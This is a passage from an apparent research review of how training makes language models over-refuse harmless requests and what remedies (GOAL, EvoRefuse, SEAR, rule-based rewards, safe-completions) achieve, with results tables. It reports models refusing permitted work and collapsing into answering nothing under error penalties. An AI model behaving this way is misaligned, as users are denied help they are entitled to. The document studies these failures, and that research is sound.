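m = log p(refusal) − log p(helpful answer).

A margin of 0 means that the two replies are equally likely, and a margin of 0.2 means that the refusal is about 1.2 times as likely. The argument about how training changes this margin has four steps:

1. For each reply, calculate the gradient of the training loss. Call the two gradients g_refuse and g_help. Moving the parameters against a gradient makes that reply more likely.
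2. A training step on harmful examples moves the parameters by −ηḡ, where ḡ is the average gradient of those examples and η is the step size.
3. If the step is small, the look-alike's margin changes by about η(g_refuse · ḡ − g_help · ḡ).
4. The margin therefore rises whenever the harmful examples' gradient overlaps more with g_refuse than with g_help.

If the two overlaps are 0.5 and 0.2, for example, a step of size 0.01 raises the margin by 0.003. One step has little effect, but harmful examples push in much the same direction every time, so their effects add up.

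Chen and colleagues found that ten directions capture 82% to 89% of the average harmful gradient, measured by squared length. For 70% to 84% of the look-alikes they tested, the overlap in those directions was large enough to guarantee that a small step on harmful examples would raise the margin. The predicted changes in the margin correlated only modestly with the actual changes, at 0.24 to 0.37. Chen and colleagues do not present this overlap as the sole cause of over-refusal.

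The gradients from harmful examples share a few directions partly because refusals are so alike. When Chen and colleagues paired ordinary harmless prompts with helpful answers, ten directions captured 29% of the gradients' squared length. That rose to 57% when they paired harmless prompts with refusals, and it was 78% for harmful prompts with refusals.

The toy model with two features behaves similarly. Suppose the training data now include the look-alike with its correct answer, but with two harmful prompts for every look-alike, as in Chen and colleagues' data. Refusal of the look-alike still climbs from 5% to about 27% at first. Coming back down takes more than ten times as long as the climb, because updates get smaller as the model gets more prompts right.

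The remedy, GOAL, removes the part of each look-alike's update that lies in the ten shared directions and leaves the updates from harmful examples alone. For 70% to 76% of look-alikes, a step towards the helpful answer along those directions would have raised the probability of refusal even more, although training on a helpful answer should work against refusal. GOAL also includes a term like DCR's that separates the representations of harmful prompts and look-alikes.

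The table gives the share of hard OR-Bench prompts that each model answered. "Projection only" means that Chen and colleagues removed the shared directions but left out the extra term:

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Projection only | Full GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion parameters | 26% | 66% | 72% | 77% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 13 billion parameters | 20% | 59% | 70% | 73% |
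| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 62% | 58% | 66% | 70% |

With GOAL, the share of safe replies on a test of harmful requests stayed at 96% or 97%. Human raters also checked 200 replies from the smaller Llama model and found refusals in 10%, compared with 21.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

In the Llama models, though, most of the improvement came from correct labels. Ordinary fine-tuning on 500 examples raised the smaller model's figure by 40 percentage points, and GOAL added another 11. In Gemma, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the figure on these prompts but raised it from 70% to 81% on XSTest.

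### Why spillover is not deception

Spillover is a side effect of updates that improve the score on other prompts. It is not deception in the technical sense, because refusing a look-alike never improves the score in these fine-tuning studies. If the data contain no look-alikes, refusing them doesn't affect the score, so a model that refuses every dangerous-sounding prompt can score the same as one that refuses only harmful ones. If the data contain look-alikes with correct answers, refusing them makes the score worse.

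The toy model's training loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so it has no false optimum. Refusal of the look-alike still rises more than fivefold before it falls, which shows that spillover can happen without a false optimum or a barrier to cross.

Over-refusal somewhat resembles the problem of misleading schema averages in the theory of genetic algorithms. When there are two harmful prompts for every harmless look-alike, a dangerous-sounding word usually goes with refusal, much as a schema's average can favour the wrong digit. But schemas group candidate solutions, whereas the word groups prompts. A model that also considers intention can get every prompt right, and its score can keep improving until it does.

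Reinforcement learning can also produce spillover. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two models to judge whether Python functions were correct. Answering "correct" always earned a fixed reward, while answering "buggy" earned a larger one only if the model also gave an input on which the function failed. No such input exists for a correct function, so calling it buggy never earned a reward.

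Bottman and Oblomkov varied the expected reward for calling a buggy function "buggy", given each model's initial success rate. When this was twice the fixed reward, the models recognised correct functions about as often as before training. When it was three times the fixed reward, they recognised only 45% and 52% of correct functions. Updates from the buggy functions had made the models more likely to call correct ones buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov had estimated from gradient overlaps measured before training that this would start at a ratio of about 2.2.

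### Learning to say "I don't know"

The best evidence for a real trap comes from models penalized for wrong answers during training. Under a common rule, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one loses λ, and "I don't know" earns 0. With λ = 4.5, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds about 82%. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained language models under this kind of rule in *Abstention as an Action*. Within ten training steps, the rule had led the models to stop answering questions they could still solve.

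The explanation depends on shared parameters. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions, which are easy, and a 20% chance on the other half, which are hard. With λ = 4.5, answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4. A model that answers everything loses about 1.5 per question, while one that answers only the easy half earns 0.225. If the model could adjust its willingness to answer each question separately, it would learn to answer the easy ones. But if it adjusts a tendency that all questions share, the heavy losses on hard questions also reduce its willingness to answer easy ones.

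The usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model should pull a model back from over-refusal, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull fades as the model nears total refusal. If the model answers with probability p, both the reward's push and the penalty's pull contain the factor p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p does. For a model that initially answered 88% of questions, the pull is about 56 times weaker at an answer rate of 0.1% than at 50%, even though the model has drifted much further. An entropy bonus fades in the same way.

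The training curve can hide the problem because the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero as the model stops answering. An engineer watching only the reward would see steady improvement. GRPO, which compares several replies to the same prompt, also scales rewards in a way that gives every penalty the same effect as λ = 1 when answers become rare. Training then favours answering whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, even if the designers chose a penalty that makes 82% the right threshold.

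Che and colleagues address this by removing "I don't know" from training. The model always answers and reports its confidence, and training rewards it when that confidence is accurate. The deployed system then withholds answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. In their experiments, this improved accuracy and calibration while also increasing the share of questions answered.

Other results suggest that penalties for errors don't always cause this collapse. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, especially in larger models. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), researchers only told models about the penalty and asked them to maximise their score. The models almost never abstained, even as the penalty rose from 1 to 100, so the silence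 that Che and colleagues saw probably came from the training updates rather than from knowing about the penalty.

Even this collapse into total abstention isn't quite a local optimum, because the model can leave it without lowering the training objective. Che and colleagues describe it as a plateau that the model can escape, though escaping can take exponentially long. Their single run with a 7-billion-parameter model did eventually escape. The difference between a plateau and a local optimum may not matter to an engineer with a limited budget.

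Shared parameters can still create true local optima. A chatbot might use one shared ability to recognise harm and lose points whenever it used that ability badly. It could then stop practising before it became competent, like the earlier learner that needed both judgement and willingness to act. The three fine-tuning studies don't rule this out, because their models learn from sample answers even if they would not have produced those answers themselves.

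Safety training can also meet one of Che and colleagues' conditions, which is that answering everything loses points on average. The recipe in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses five harmful prompts for every harmless one. If each helpful answer to a harmless prompt earned 1 point and each answer to a harmful prompt lost 1 point, answering everything would average about −0.67 points per prompt. But Beam's judge also scores replies to harmless prompts, and scaling up the teacher model used for safety training nearly halved over-refusals.

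### Does the evidence fit a trap?

If over-refusal is a trap, a model that already refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that look similar should keep doing so when trained under the objective that made another model over-refuse. None of these studies tested this. The closest experiment is a logic task by Bottman and Oblomkov, in which a model decides whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. Much like refusing, claiming without proof that the statement follows earns a guaranteed reward. Showing that it doesn't follow earns more, but only if a checker accepts the model's reasoning.

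Bottman and Oblomkov set the rewards so that an attempt initially earned 92% as much as the unproved claim. In three runs that began with these rewards, the share of honest verdicts on statements that don't follow fell to between 4% and 15%. Three other runs trained first with more generous rewards, which improved their success rate, and stayed at 67% or higher after switching to the first set. The prediction therefore holds in a related task, where models kept a skill they had learned under one set of rewards after switching to another that would have deterred a less skilled model from trying.

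The same runs support the prediction that the outcome depends on the starting point, at least over a short period. But the runs that had fallen to between 4% and 15% recovered to between 20% and 47% after 160 steps, which looks more like slow learning than a trap. Lu and colleagues' results also depend on the starting point, since the same safety fine-tuning led to much less over-refusal after DCR. But their fine-tuning data contained no look-alikes, so neither outcome would have scored better. Chen and colleagues repeated their training with five random seeds and got compliance rates that varied by less than one percentage point, but every run began from the same trained model. Whether different starting points still lead to different outcomes after long training is untested.

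The evidence from supervised fine-tuning contradicts the prediction that behaviour between refusal and competence scores worse than either. In all three of Chen and colleagues' models, ordinary fine-tuning with correct labels lowered the average refusal margin on look-alikes from between 0.16 and 0.22 to between −0.08 and −0.09. The models went from favouring refusal to favouring the helpful answer through a series of small updates, each meant to reduce the loss. Chen and colleagues also prove that a small step can make the helpful answer to a look-alike more likely even after GOAL removes the shared directions, as long as some of the gradient remains.

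The prediction is untested for the rewards used in reinforcement learning. To test it, researchers would have to take the reward that trained an over-refusing chatbot and use it to score a series of policies between that chatbot and a more helpful one. The result may differ between rewards. OpenAI's reward in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives credit for safe alternatives when full help would be harmful, so a partly helpful reply can outscore a bare refusal.

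Better search under an unchanged objective reduced over-refusal, as the trap account predicts. The clearest case is the projection-only version of GOAL, which uses the same data and loss as ordinary fine-tuning and changes only the updates. With it, models answered 6 to 11 percentage points more of the hard OR-Bench prompts. When Chen and colleagues instead changed the objective by halving the weight on harmful examples, the smaller Llama model gained only 3 points, and its safe replies to harmful requests fell from 96% to 86%. However, better updates would also help a model that was learning slowly rather than trapped, and ordinary fine-tuning had already moved both Llama models most of the way out of refusal.

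## Have diversity and exploration methods reduced over-refusal?

Developers can add variety to the prompts a model trains on, to the replies it samples, or to a population of models trained side by side. More varied prompts have reduced over-refusal, and a reward for exploratory reasoning has improved the balance between safety and helpfulness. Both methods changed the data or the reward as well as the model's exploration. No published study appears to have tested over-refusal in a diverse population of language models.

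### Evolving harmless prompts

Fine-tuning can correct over-refusal more directly if the data include harmless prompts that the model wrongly refuses. In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) find such prompts with an evolutionary algorithm. The candidates are prompts, and a prompt's fitness depends on how reliably a target model, Llama 3.1 8B, refuses it. Each round has four steps:

1. **Mutation.** GPT-4o rewrites the current prompt in several ways. It may add a suspicious-sounding context, insert violent words, or make the tone extremely angry or desperate. It also explains why each new prompt is harmless, and a GPT-4o judge discards any that it considers unsafe.
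2. **Scoring.** The target model replies ten times to each remaining prompt. A classifier estimates the probability that each reply is a refusal, and the score averages the logarithms of these estimates. Replies that the model was confident in giving add a little to the score.
3. **Recombination.** GPT-4o merges pairs of the four best prompts into two new ones, which go through the same safety check.
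4. **Simulated annealing.** The best new prompt replaces the current one if it scores at least as well. If it scores lower by Δ, it still replaces it with probability e^(−Δ/τ). The "temperature" τ falls from 0.1 to 0.05 over ten rounds, so a prompt that scores 0.1 lower is accepted 37% of the time at first and 14% later. This helps the search leave local optima among prompts.

One prompt of this kind asks for a "dangerous" cake recipe that could "explode" with flavour. Llama refused it but complied when Wu and colleagues changed the two words to "bold" and "burst".

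The search started from 800 prompts and produced a test set of 582 after safety filtering. GPT-4o refused 27% of them, compared with 8% of XSTest's safe prompts, and Claude 3.5 refused 74%, compared with 19%. The search targeted neither model, so the prompts expose weaknesses that several models share.

For training, Wu and colleagues made a separate set of 3,000 prompts with helpful answers from GPT-4o. They added it to a collection of safety data and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the mixture. For comparison, they replaced their prompts with prompts from other sources. DPO, in the last row, trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

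| Harmless prompts added to the safety data | XSTest refused | SGTest refused | EvoRefuse test refused | Harmful HarmBench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 11% | 14% | 65% | 94% |
| None | 47% | 45% | 93% | 100% |
| OR-Bench | 10% | 14% | 45% | 98% |
| PromptAgent | 9% | 10% | 43% | 98% |
| PHTest | 9% | 11% | 39% | 97% |
| EvoRefuse | 6% | 8% | 32% | 96% |
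| EvoRefuse, with DPO | 2% | 1% | 30% | 89% |

Wu and colleagues report up to 29.85% fewer over-refusals than with the next-best training data. The same search produced the training prompts and one of the three over-refusal tests, but the reduction is also about 30% on the other two tests. The absolute reduction is small; on XSTest, it is three percentage points, or about eight of the 250 safe prompts. With a system prompt to refuse unsafe requests, the relative reduction fell to about 14%.

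The evolutionary search improves the training data and ends before fine-tuning, which is done in the ordinary way. The comparison therefore shows that these prompts are better training material, but it doesn't show that the original model was caught in a trap. The EvoRefuse prompts also had an advantage over the public collections because the search had tailored them to the mistakes of the model that Wu and colleagues then trained.

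### Are the evolved prompts really harmless?

A search that rewards refusal can raise a prompt's score by making the prompt harmful. EvoRefuse relies on a GPT-4o judge to prevent this, but it tells the judge that the vast majority of the prompts are harmless and not to assume otherwise unless it is certain. Despite this leniency, three human annotators rated 93% of the test prompts safe, 5% debatable and 2% unsafe.

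Such ratings depend on who gives them. The same annotators also rated 93% of OR-Bench prompts safe. *ORFuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked 20 volunteers about a sample from OR-Bench's hard set, and the majority considered about half of the prompts harmful. The two studies may have drawn on different parts of OR-Bench. Still, the gap matters for the fine-tuning results in the previous section, because several of them used hard OR-Bench prompts, and refusing a prompt that people consider harmful is not clearly a mistake.

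ORFuzz is an evolutionary search for over-refused prompts that includes apparent harm in its score. The score is (r − h + 1)/2, where r is the estimated probability of a safety refusal and h is the estimated probability that people would find the prompt harmful. With r = 0.9, a prompt scores 0.9 if h is 0.1 but only 0.55 if h is 0.8. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model that estimates h on the volunteers' ratings. They also divided the starting prompts into eight subject categories so that the search wouldn't concentrate on one. Ten models refused the resulting 1,855 prompts 64% of the time on average. Zhang and colleagues use these prompts for testing, not training.

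Keeping the best prompt in each category could spread the search more systematically. *DéjàQ* (2026) does this with MAP-Elites to evolve training questions that are hard but solvable. For over-refusal, each category could combine a subject with an alarming word, so the search would keep a confusing chemistry question even if the model refused medical questions more often.

### Rewarding wide-ranging reasoning

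Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so training can also encourage exploration in that reasoning. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* describes SEAR, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. On harmful prompts, its training rewards reasoning that explores risky interpretations of the request and separately rewards a safe final answer. Examining what a harmful request would involve is intended to make the model better at recognising harmless ones.

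Half of the training prompts are harmful. For these, the reward is up to 0.3 for the reasoning and up to 1 for the final answer. The other half are harmless, and their reward measures helpfulness and penalises refusal. A tenth of the harmless prompts come from OR-Bench. This mixture is meant to prevent the collapse into refusal that Kim and colleagues saw when they trained only on harmful prompts.

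The researchers first added the two rewards together and applied the total to the whole reply. A reply scoring 0.3 for its reasoning and 0.7 for its answer gets the same total as one scoring 0 and 1, so the total doesn't show which part needs to change. The answers soon became about as safe as they could get, while the reasoning reward kept driving the updates. The reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful.

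Next, the researchers skipped replies whose answers already had the maximum safety score. This had the opposite effect and made the reasoning more cautious, because the starting model tended to produce cautious reasoning and safe answers together. Training became stable when the researchers rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately and compared each reward only with those for the same part of other replies to the same prompt.

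The main results are for three versions with the same starting model, data and reward models. Each is an average of four training runs:

| Reward on harmful prompts | Combined safety and compliance score |
|---|---|
| Safe answer only | 0.892 |
| Exploration and safe answer, added together | 0.910 |
| Exploration and safe answer, kept separate (SEAR) | 0.930 |

The score is √((s² + c²)/2), where s is the share of automated attacks the model resists and c is the share of harmless prompts resembling attacks that it answers. This formula favors models that do much better on one measure than the other. A model that refused everything would score 0.71, the same as one that managed 71% on both measures. A score of 0.930 could mean 93% on both, or 100% on attacks and 85% on harmless prompts, so the score doesn't show how much over-refusal fell.

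The increase from 0.892 to 0.910 comes from a new reward, so it can't be credited to search alone. The increase from 0.910 to 0.930 is closer to a pure change in search, since both versions use the same two rewards. But when the rewards are separate, the reasoning no longer gets credit or blame for the answer that follows it. This changes what the reasoning is trained to do, as well as how efficiently the model learns.

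This kind of exploration produces harmful text. During training, the text can stay on the developer's machines, whereas a robot that explores has real collisions. But the trained model still reasons this way after release, so anyone who can read its reasoning could see harmful material. Its safety score covers only the final answer. On the other hand, SEAR seems better at recovering from bad reasoning. When harmful text replaced the start of its reasoning, its answers to clearly harmful prompts scored 0.90 for safety, compared with 0.89 for the version with one combined reward and 0.87 for the version with no exploration reward.

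### Why entropy bonuses are hard to set

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probabilities. It is the sum of −p log p over the possible choices, so it is zero when one choice is certain. Reinforcement learning often lowers a language model's entropy until its replies become nearly identical, which researchers call entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) attributes this mainly to updates that reinforce words in above-average replies. An entropy bonus is meant to counteract the collapse by rewarding the model for higher entropy.

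The right size for the bonus varies between tasks and during training. *Magistral* (2025) reports that one setting let entropy fall when a model trained on mathematics, but made it rise far too high when the data also included code. Changing the limit on how much a single update can raise a word's probability worked better in both cases. *What Broke & Why* (2026) argues that no fixed bonus is stable, because one that offsets the collapse early in training may later be too weak, or so strong that the model produces noise. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) warns that existing remedies for collapse can cause an entropy explosion.

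Adjustable bonuses may avoid some of these problems:

- *Scaling Up RL* (2025) tests a bonus that switches on and off to keep entropy near a target. It works but needs careful calibration.
- *SCOPE-RL* (2025) keeps entropy within a chosen range and finds that performance is best at an intermediate level.
- *Long-MDR* (2026) waits until entropy has been falling for some time and the reward has levelled off. It then returns to a saved version from before the collapse and resumes training with a stronger bonus and a lower learning rate.

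Returning to an earlier version is the most interesting of these methods for over-refusal, because helpful replies may still have been common then. But the studies mostly cover mathematics, code and research tasks, so the methods' effect on refusal is unknown.

A more basic weakness of a bonus on wording is that it can reward varied refusals more than a mix of refusing and helping. Suppose one model always refuses but chooses equally among eight phrasings, while another refuses half the time and helps half the time, with one fixed wording for each. The first has an entropy of log 8, or 2.08, and the second has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69, so the bonus would favour the model that always refuses. Novelty search would have the same problem if it compared replies by their wording, because refusals tend to follow stock phrases, which leaves plenty of room for new ones.

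### Keeping useful alternatives

Comparing meanings instead of words isn't always enough to preserve different correct solutions. In *EliteReplay*, Moussa, Lee and Kumar (2026) trained a model to turn questions into database queries and tested several ways to preserve such solutions. One of them, SetPO, adds a bonus for replies that make a group of samples more diverse in meaning. With 128 attempts per question, the model trained with SetPO solved at most 69% of questions, compared with 73.6% before training.

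The paper's own method did better. Before training, it used MAP-Elites to collect correct solutions from the original model, storing different approaches in separate cells. During training, it gave 5% of the weight to imitating these solutions. The trained model solved 74.8% of questions within 128 attempts and kept 62% of the original model's correct strategies, while the other methods kept 34% to 39%.

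Ambiguous questions are the closest parallel to delicate prompts, because both have more than one plausible reading. With 128 attempts, the EliteReplay model covered both readings of 27% of ambiguous questions, compared with 14% for the best competing method and 37% for the original model. EliteReplay therefore preserved more variety than the competing methods but still lost some.

Developers could try something similar with refusal. Before safety training, they could save safe, helpful answers to delicate prompts, then have the model keep imitating them. Moussa and colleagues did not test this. If it worked, the improvement might come from using the saved answers as extra training data rather than from better search.

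### Populations of language models

The closest published work to a population-based remedy is *EvoPref* by Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), which evolved 32 adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model. An adapter is a small set of added weights, typically less than 1% of the model's size, that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. *EvoPref* scored each adapter separately for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The algorithm favoured adapters that no other adapter beat overall on the three scores and, among those, the ones with fewer close neighbours. It also kept an archive in the form of a grid with ten levels for each score.

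The main measure was the share of 50 prompt groups that a method handled with more than 60% accuracy. EvoPref reached 82.5%, compared with 70.0% for the best gradient-based method. Removing the archive lowered the figure to 71.2%, and removing the preference for uncrowded areas lowered it to 70.0%. These two comparisons keep the scores and data fixed, so they isolate the effect of the diversity rules. But Guo and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

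Guo and colleagues' method might preserve over-refusal. An adapter that refused everything would score very well on harmlessness, so selection would keep it unless another adapter was equally harmless and more useful. In the final archives, 28% of adapters were of a cautious type that Guo and colleagues describe as potentially less helpful on harmless questions. Someone must choose which adapter to deploy, and that choice depends on how much they value helpfulness. The three scores used to index the archive also may not separate different kinds of over-refusal. An adapter that refuses chemistry questions and one that refuses medical questions can have the same scores and compete for one cell.

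In *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026) train a population of policies with gradients instead of mutation. They describe their language-model experiment as the first use of quality-diversity reinforcement learning for this purpose. Their objective adds up the policies' scores and subtracts a penalty for every pair that is both successful and similar. If two policies each score 1, the total is 1 when they behave identically and nearly 2 when they behave very differently. A policy that does nothing and scores 0 adds nothing to the total.

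The exact objective can also make a policy worse at its task to make it more different from the others. With four identical, equally good policies, the weight on each one's task score is −0.5. Hedayatian and colleagues found that such reversals in sign made training very unstable, so they fixed the weight at 1. Their language-model experiment used mathematical reasoning tasks, so it doesn't show whether the method would reduce over-refusal.

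The computing power that evolutionary methods need is a weaker objection than it used to be. EvoPref used the same 48 hours of GPU time as its gradient-based competitors, although each run had to generate about 410,000 replies for scoring. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) also evolved all the weights of models with billions of parameters, without adapters, in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. The size of the map is a harder problem. Anthropic's refusal tests cover 16 sensitive subjects, and a map that recorded only whether a model was cautious or willing in each would need 65,536 cells, each holding a separate model or adapter.

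*SafeEvolve* (2026) improves an agent together with its harness, the software and instructions around it. Despite its name, the method doesn't use competing models. It reduced harmful behaviour without broadly reducing harmless work, whereas ordinary GRPO made the agent much less useful at tasks that require tools. Because the harness changed too, we can't tell whether better search alone would have been enough.

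### Separating search from data and reward

The projection-only version of GOAL from the previous section is still the best evidence that changing the search alone can reduce over-refusal, and it added no diversity.

To test diversity directly, researchers would start with a model that over-refuses and the reward that trained it. They would continue ordinary training in one run and add a diversity rule in another, using the same prompts and number of sampled replies in both. They would then score both final models under the original reward. If the diverse run refused less and scored higher, poor exploration was part of the problem. If it refused less but scored no higher, the original reward did not favor helping over refusing, and further training without the diversity rule could bring the refusals back.

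## Does changing the reward reduce over-refusal?

A new reward reduces over-refusal most clearly when the old one rewarded refusals too much. OpenAI has published two rewards meant to balance safety and helpfulness, one developed for GPT-4 and one for GPT-5. Experiments with other models have had mixed results. In one, some models refused many more harmless requests after training, even though the reward penalised them for it.

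### A model that refused everything

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a chatbot that refused every harmless request in their tests and had a perfect safety score. They had trained it with a reward model based on people's ratings of replies. Only a third of the harmless prompts came with a refusal that the raters had marked down, and the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model therefore scored refusals of harmless prompts almost as highly as helpful answers. It also gave high scores to refusals of harmful prompts, so the chatbot lost little reward by refusing everything.

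To fix this, Mu and colleagues replaced one of the weaker replies to each harmless prompt with a refusal, then retrained the reward model. The next chatbot no longer refused everything, even though the way it searched for better replies had not changed.

They also developed rule-based rewards, which depend less on human ratings. A grader model estimates the probability that each of about 20 statements about a reply is true, such as "the reply refuses" or "the reply judges the user". The total reward is

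R = R_helpful + Σ wᵢφᵢ,

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φᵢ is mostly the grader's probability for statement i, and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose a helpful answer to a harmless question scores 2.1 for helpfulness and a refusal scores 2.0. A weight of −3 on "the reply refuses" lowers the refusal's total to −1. Mu and colleagues fitted the weights so that better replies would score at least one point more than worse ones.

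Human evaluators compared three versions of a large model:

| Training | Replies without unsafe content | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings (corrected) | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Training with the rules removed most of the over-refusal but allowed slightly more unsafe content than training with human ratings. In a smaller model, adding the rules to the reward model trained on safety ratings cut over-refusal by about 16 percentage points. The example answers used in fine-tuning also helped, since the model trained with the rules refused more harmless requests when Mu and colleagues left them out.

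### Credit for partial answers

Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models to either answer a request in full or refuse it, and rewarded them for choosing correctly. This works badly for dual-use requests, which could serve a good or a bad purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* compares responses to two prompts that ask for the same technical details about setting off a firework compound from a distance. The older model o3 answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the blunter one. GPT-5 withheld the requested figures even when the wording was neutral, but it listed the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

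Safe-completion training, used for GPT-5, scores the reply itself. One reward model rates the reply's safety, s, and another rates its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is h × s. A severe violation of the safety policy makes s zero, and a minor one gives a value between 0 and 1. A reply can be helpful directly, by doing the task, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. Both ratings cover only the final reply, whereas the reward in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* also covers the reasoning.

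Here are three replies to a dual-use request, with invented scores:

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | New reward | Old reward if refusing is correct | Old reward if answering is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Full unsafe answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under an all-or-nothing reward, the partial answer earns nothing whichever choice is correct. Under the new reward it earns the most.

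If the request is harmless, a full answer is safe too, so a refusal earns 0.2, a partial answer 0.6 and a full answer 1. Rewarding partial answers more than refusals can speed up learning by giving the model an intermediate step towards full help. Suppose a model gives a full answer 0.1% of the time, a partial answer 5% of the time, and otherwise refuses. Fewer than 1% of groups of eight sampled replies contain a full answer. In the rest, every reply earns 0 under the old reward, so the model learns nothing. About a third of groups contain a partial answer, and training on each of these with the new reward makes partial answers more likely.

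The new reward also changes which policy is best. Let q be the probability that a full answer would be harmful, and suppose the model can't tell whether it would be. A full answer earns 1 − q on average and a partial answer earns 0.6, so the model should answer in full when q is below 0.4 and in part when q is higher. A bare refusal is never the best reply. Under the earlier fixed penalty P, doing nothing was best whenever q exceeded 1/(1 + P).

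The product reward depends on partial answers being available. With the same numbers, a model that could only refuse or answer in full would earn more by answering whenever the chance of harm was below 80%, because an unsafe answer earns 0 instead of a negative score. OpenAI makes partial answers available before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the model on examples that include full answers, safe partial answers, and refusals that suggest alternatives.

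### Testing safe-completions

OpenAI tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. A reasoning model classified each reply as safe or unsafe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

In a controlled comparison, researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on benign and malicious ones. It was slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and more than one point more helpful on malicious prompts. In a second comparison, GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. It was also more helpful on all three kinds of prompt, but GPT-5 differs from o3 in much more than its safety training.

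Human reviewers then compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's safety policy:

| Model | Replies rated safe | Rated more helpful than the other model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |

These results are limited evidence about over-refusal, which concerns harmless prompts, because helpfulness rose only slightly on those prompts in the controlled comparison. It rose most on malicious prompts, where a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice or a useful alternative scores 2 or 3. That gain reflects more useful justified refusals. A test with 620 biology prompts is more relevant because it included harmless prompts that looked dangerous. On this test, safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point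 without reducing safety.

The controlled comparison also can't isolate the effect of the reward, because the researchers changed the example answers at the same time.

### Training under a penalty for refusing

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) changed the reward without adding new example answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 12,000 prompts, of which 40% were harmful, 30% were borderline but acceptable, and 30% were general instructions. Jev, a commercial judge, estimated the probability that a reply was harmful (p_harm) and the probability that it was a refusal (p_ref). The basic reward was 1 − p_harm on harmful prompts and 1 − p_ref on all others.

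Other versions changed one part of this reward:

- **Yes-or-no harm score:** a reply to a harmful prompt earned 1 if p_harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise.
- **Second judge:** GPT-4o mini decided the cases in which Jev was unsure whether a reply to a harmful prompt was harmful.
- **Helpfulness:** on borderline and general prompts, the reward was h/4 − p_ref, where h is a helpfulness score from 0 to 4.

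Every version therefore penalised the model for refusing borderline and general prompts. The table gives the results of two runs for each reward. "Preferred" means how often another model preferred the trained model's answers to ordinary instructions over the original model's:

| Model and reward | Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Preferred | Harmful HarmBench requests that succeeded |
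|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 29% | 8% | (50%) | 29% |
| Llama, basic | 26%, 16% | 6%, 7% | 23%, 34% | 4%, 15% |
| Llama, yes-or-no harm score | 9%, 24% | 5%, 3% | 28%, 34% | 16%, 17% |
| Llama, second judge | 50%, 39% | 8%, 5% | 17%, 26% | 2%, 10% |
| Llama, helpfulness | 43%, 23% | 7%, 8% | 59%, 53% | 2%, 3% |
| Qwen, before training | 18% | 8% | (50%) | 24% |
| Qwen, basic | 48%, 77% | 10%, 21% | 17%, 20% | 5%, 5% |
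| Qwen, helpfulness | 70%, 27% | 24%, 10% | 44%, 47% | 3%, 12% |

The helpfulness term greatly improved answers to ordinary instructions but didn't reliably reduce over-refusal. Llama refused more of the hard OR-Bench prompts with the term than with the basic reward. With Qwen, refusals rose in one run and fell in the other. Results varied so much between runs that small differences are weak evidence of an effect.

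The basic reward also made answers shorter. Llama's answers to ordinary instructions averaged 444 tokens (word pieces) before training, and 183 and 283 after the two runs. With the helpfulness term, they averaged 316 and 307. The basic reward required only that the model not refuse, so a thin answer received the same reward as a thorough one. The short answers are not evidence of a trap, because the model was doing what the reward favoured.

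Over-refusal needs a different explanation, because refusing a harmless prompt lowered the reward in every version. Refusal may have spread from the harmful prompts, where a bare refusal earned nearly the full reward and a useful alternative earned no more. The results with the second judge fit this explanation. In a human-labelled sample, GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged 58% of the harmless replies that Jev was unsure about. Penalising these replies probably pushed Llama towards outright refusal, which then spread to borderline prompts. GOAL addresses this kind of spread more directly by changing the training updates instead of the reward. Lee and colleagues list over-refusal on borderline prompts as an open issue.

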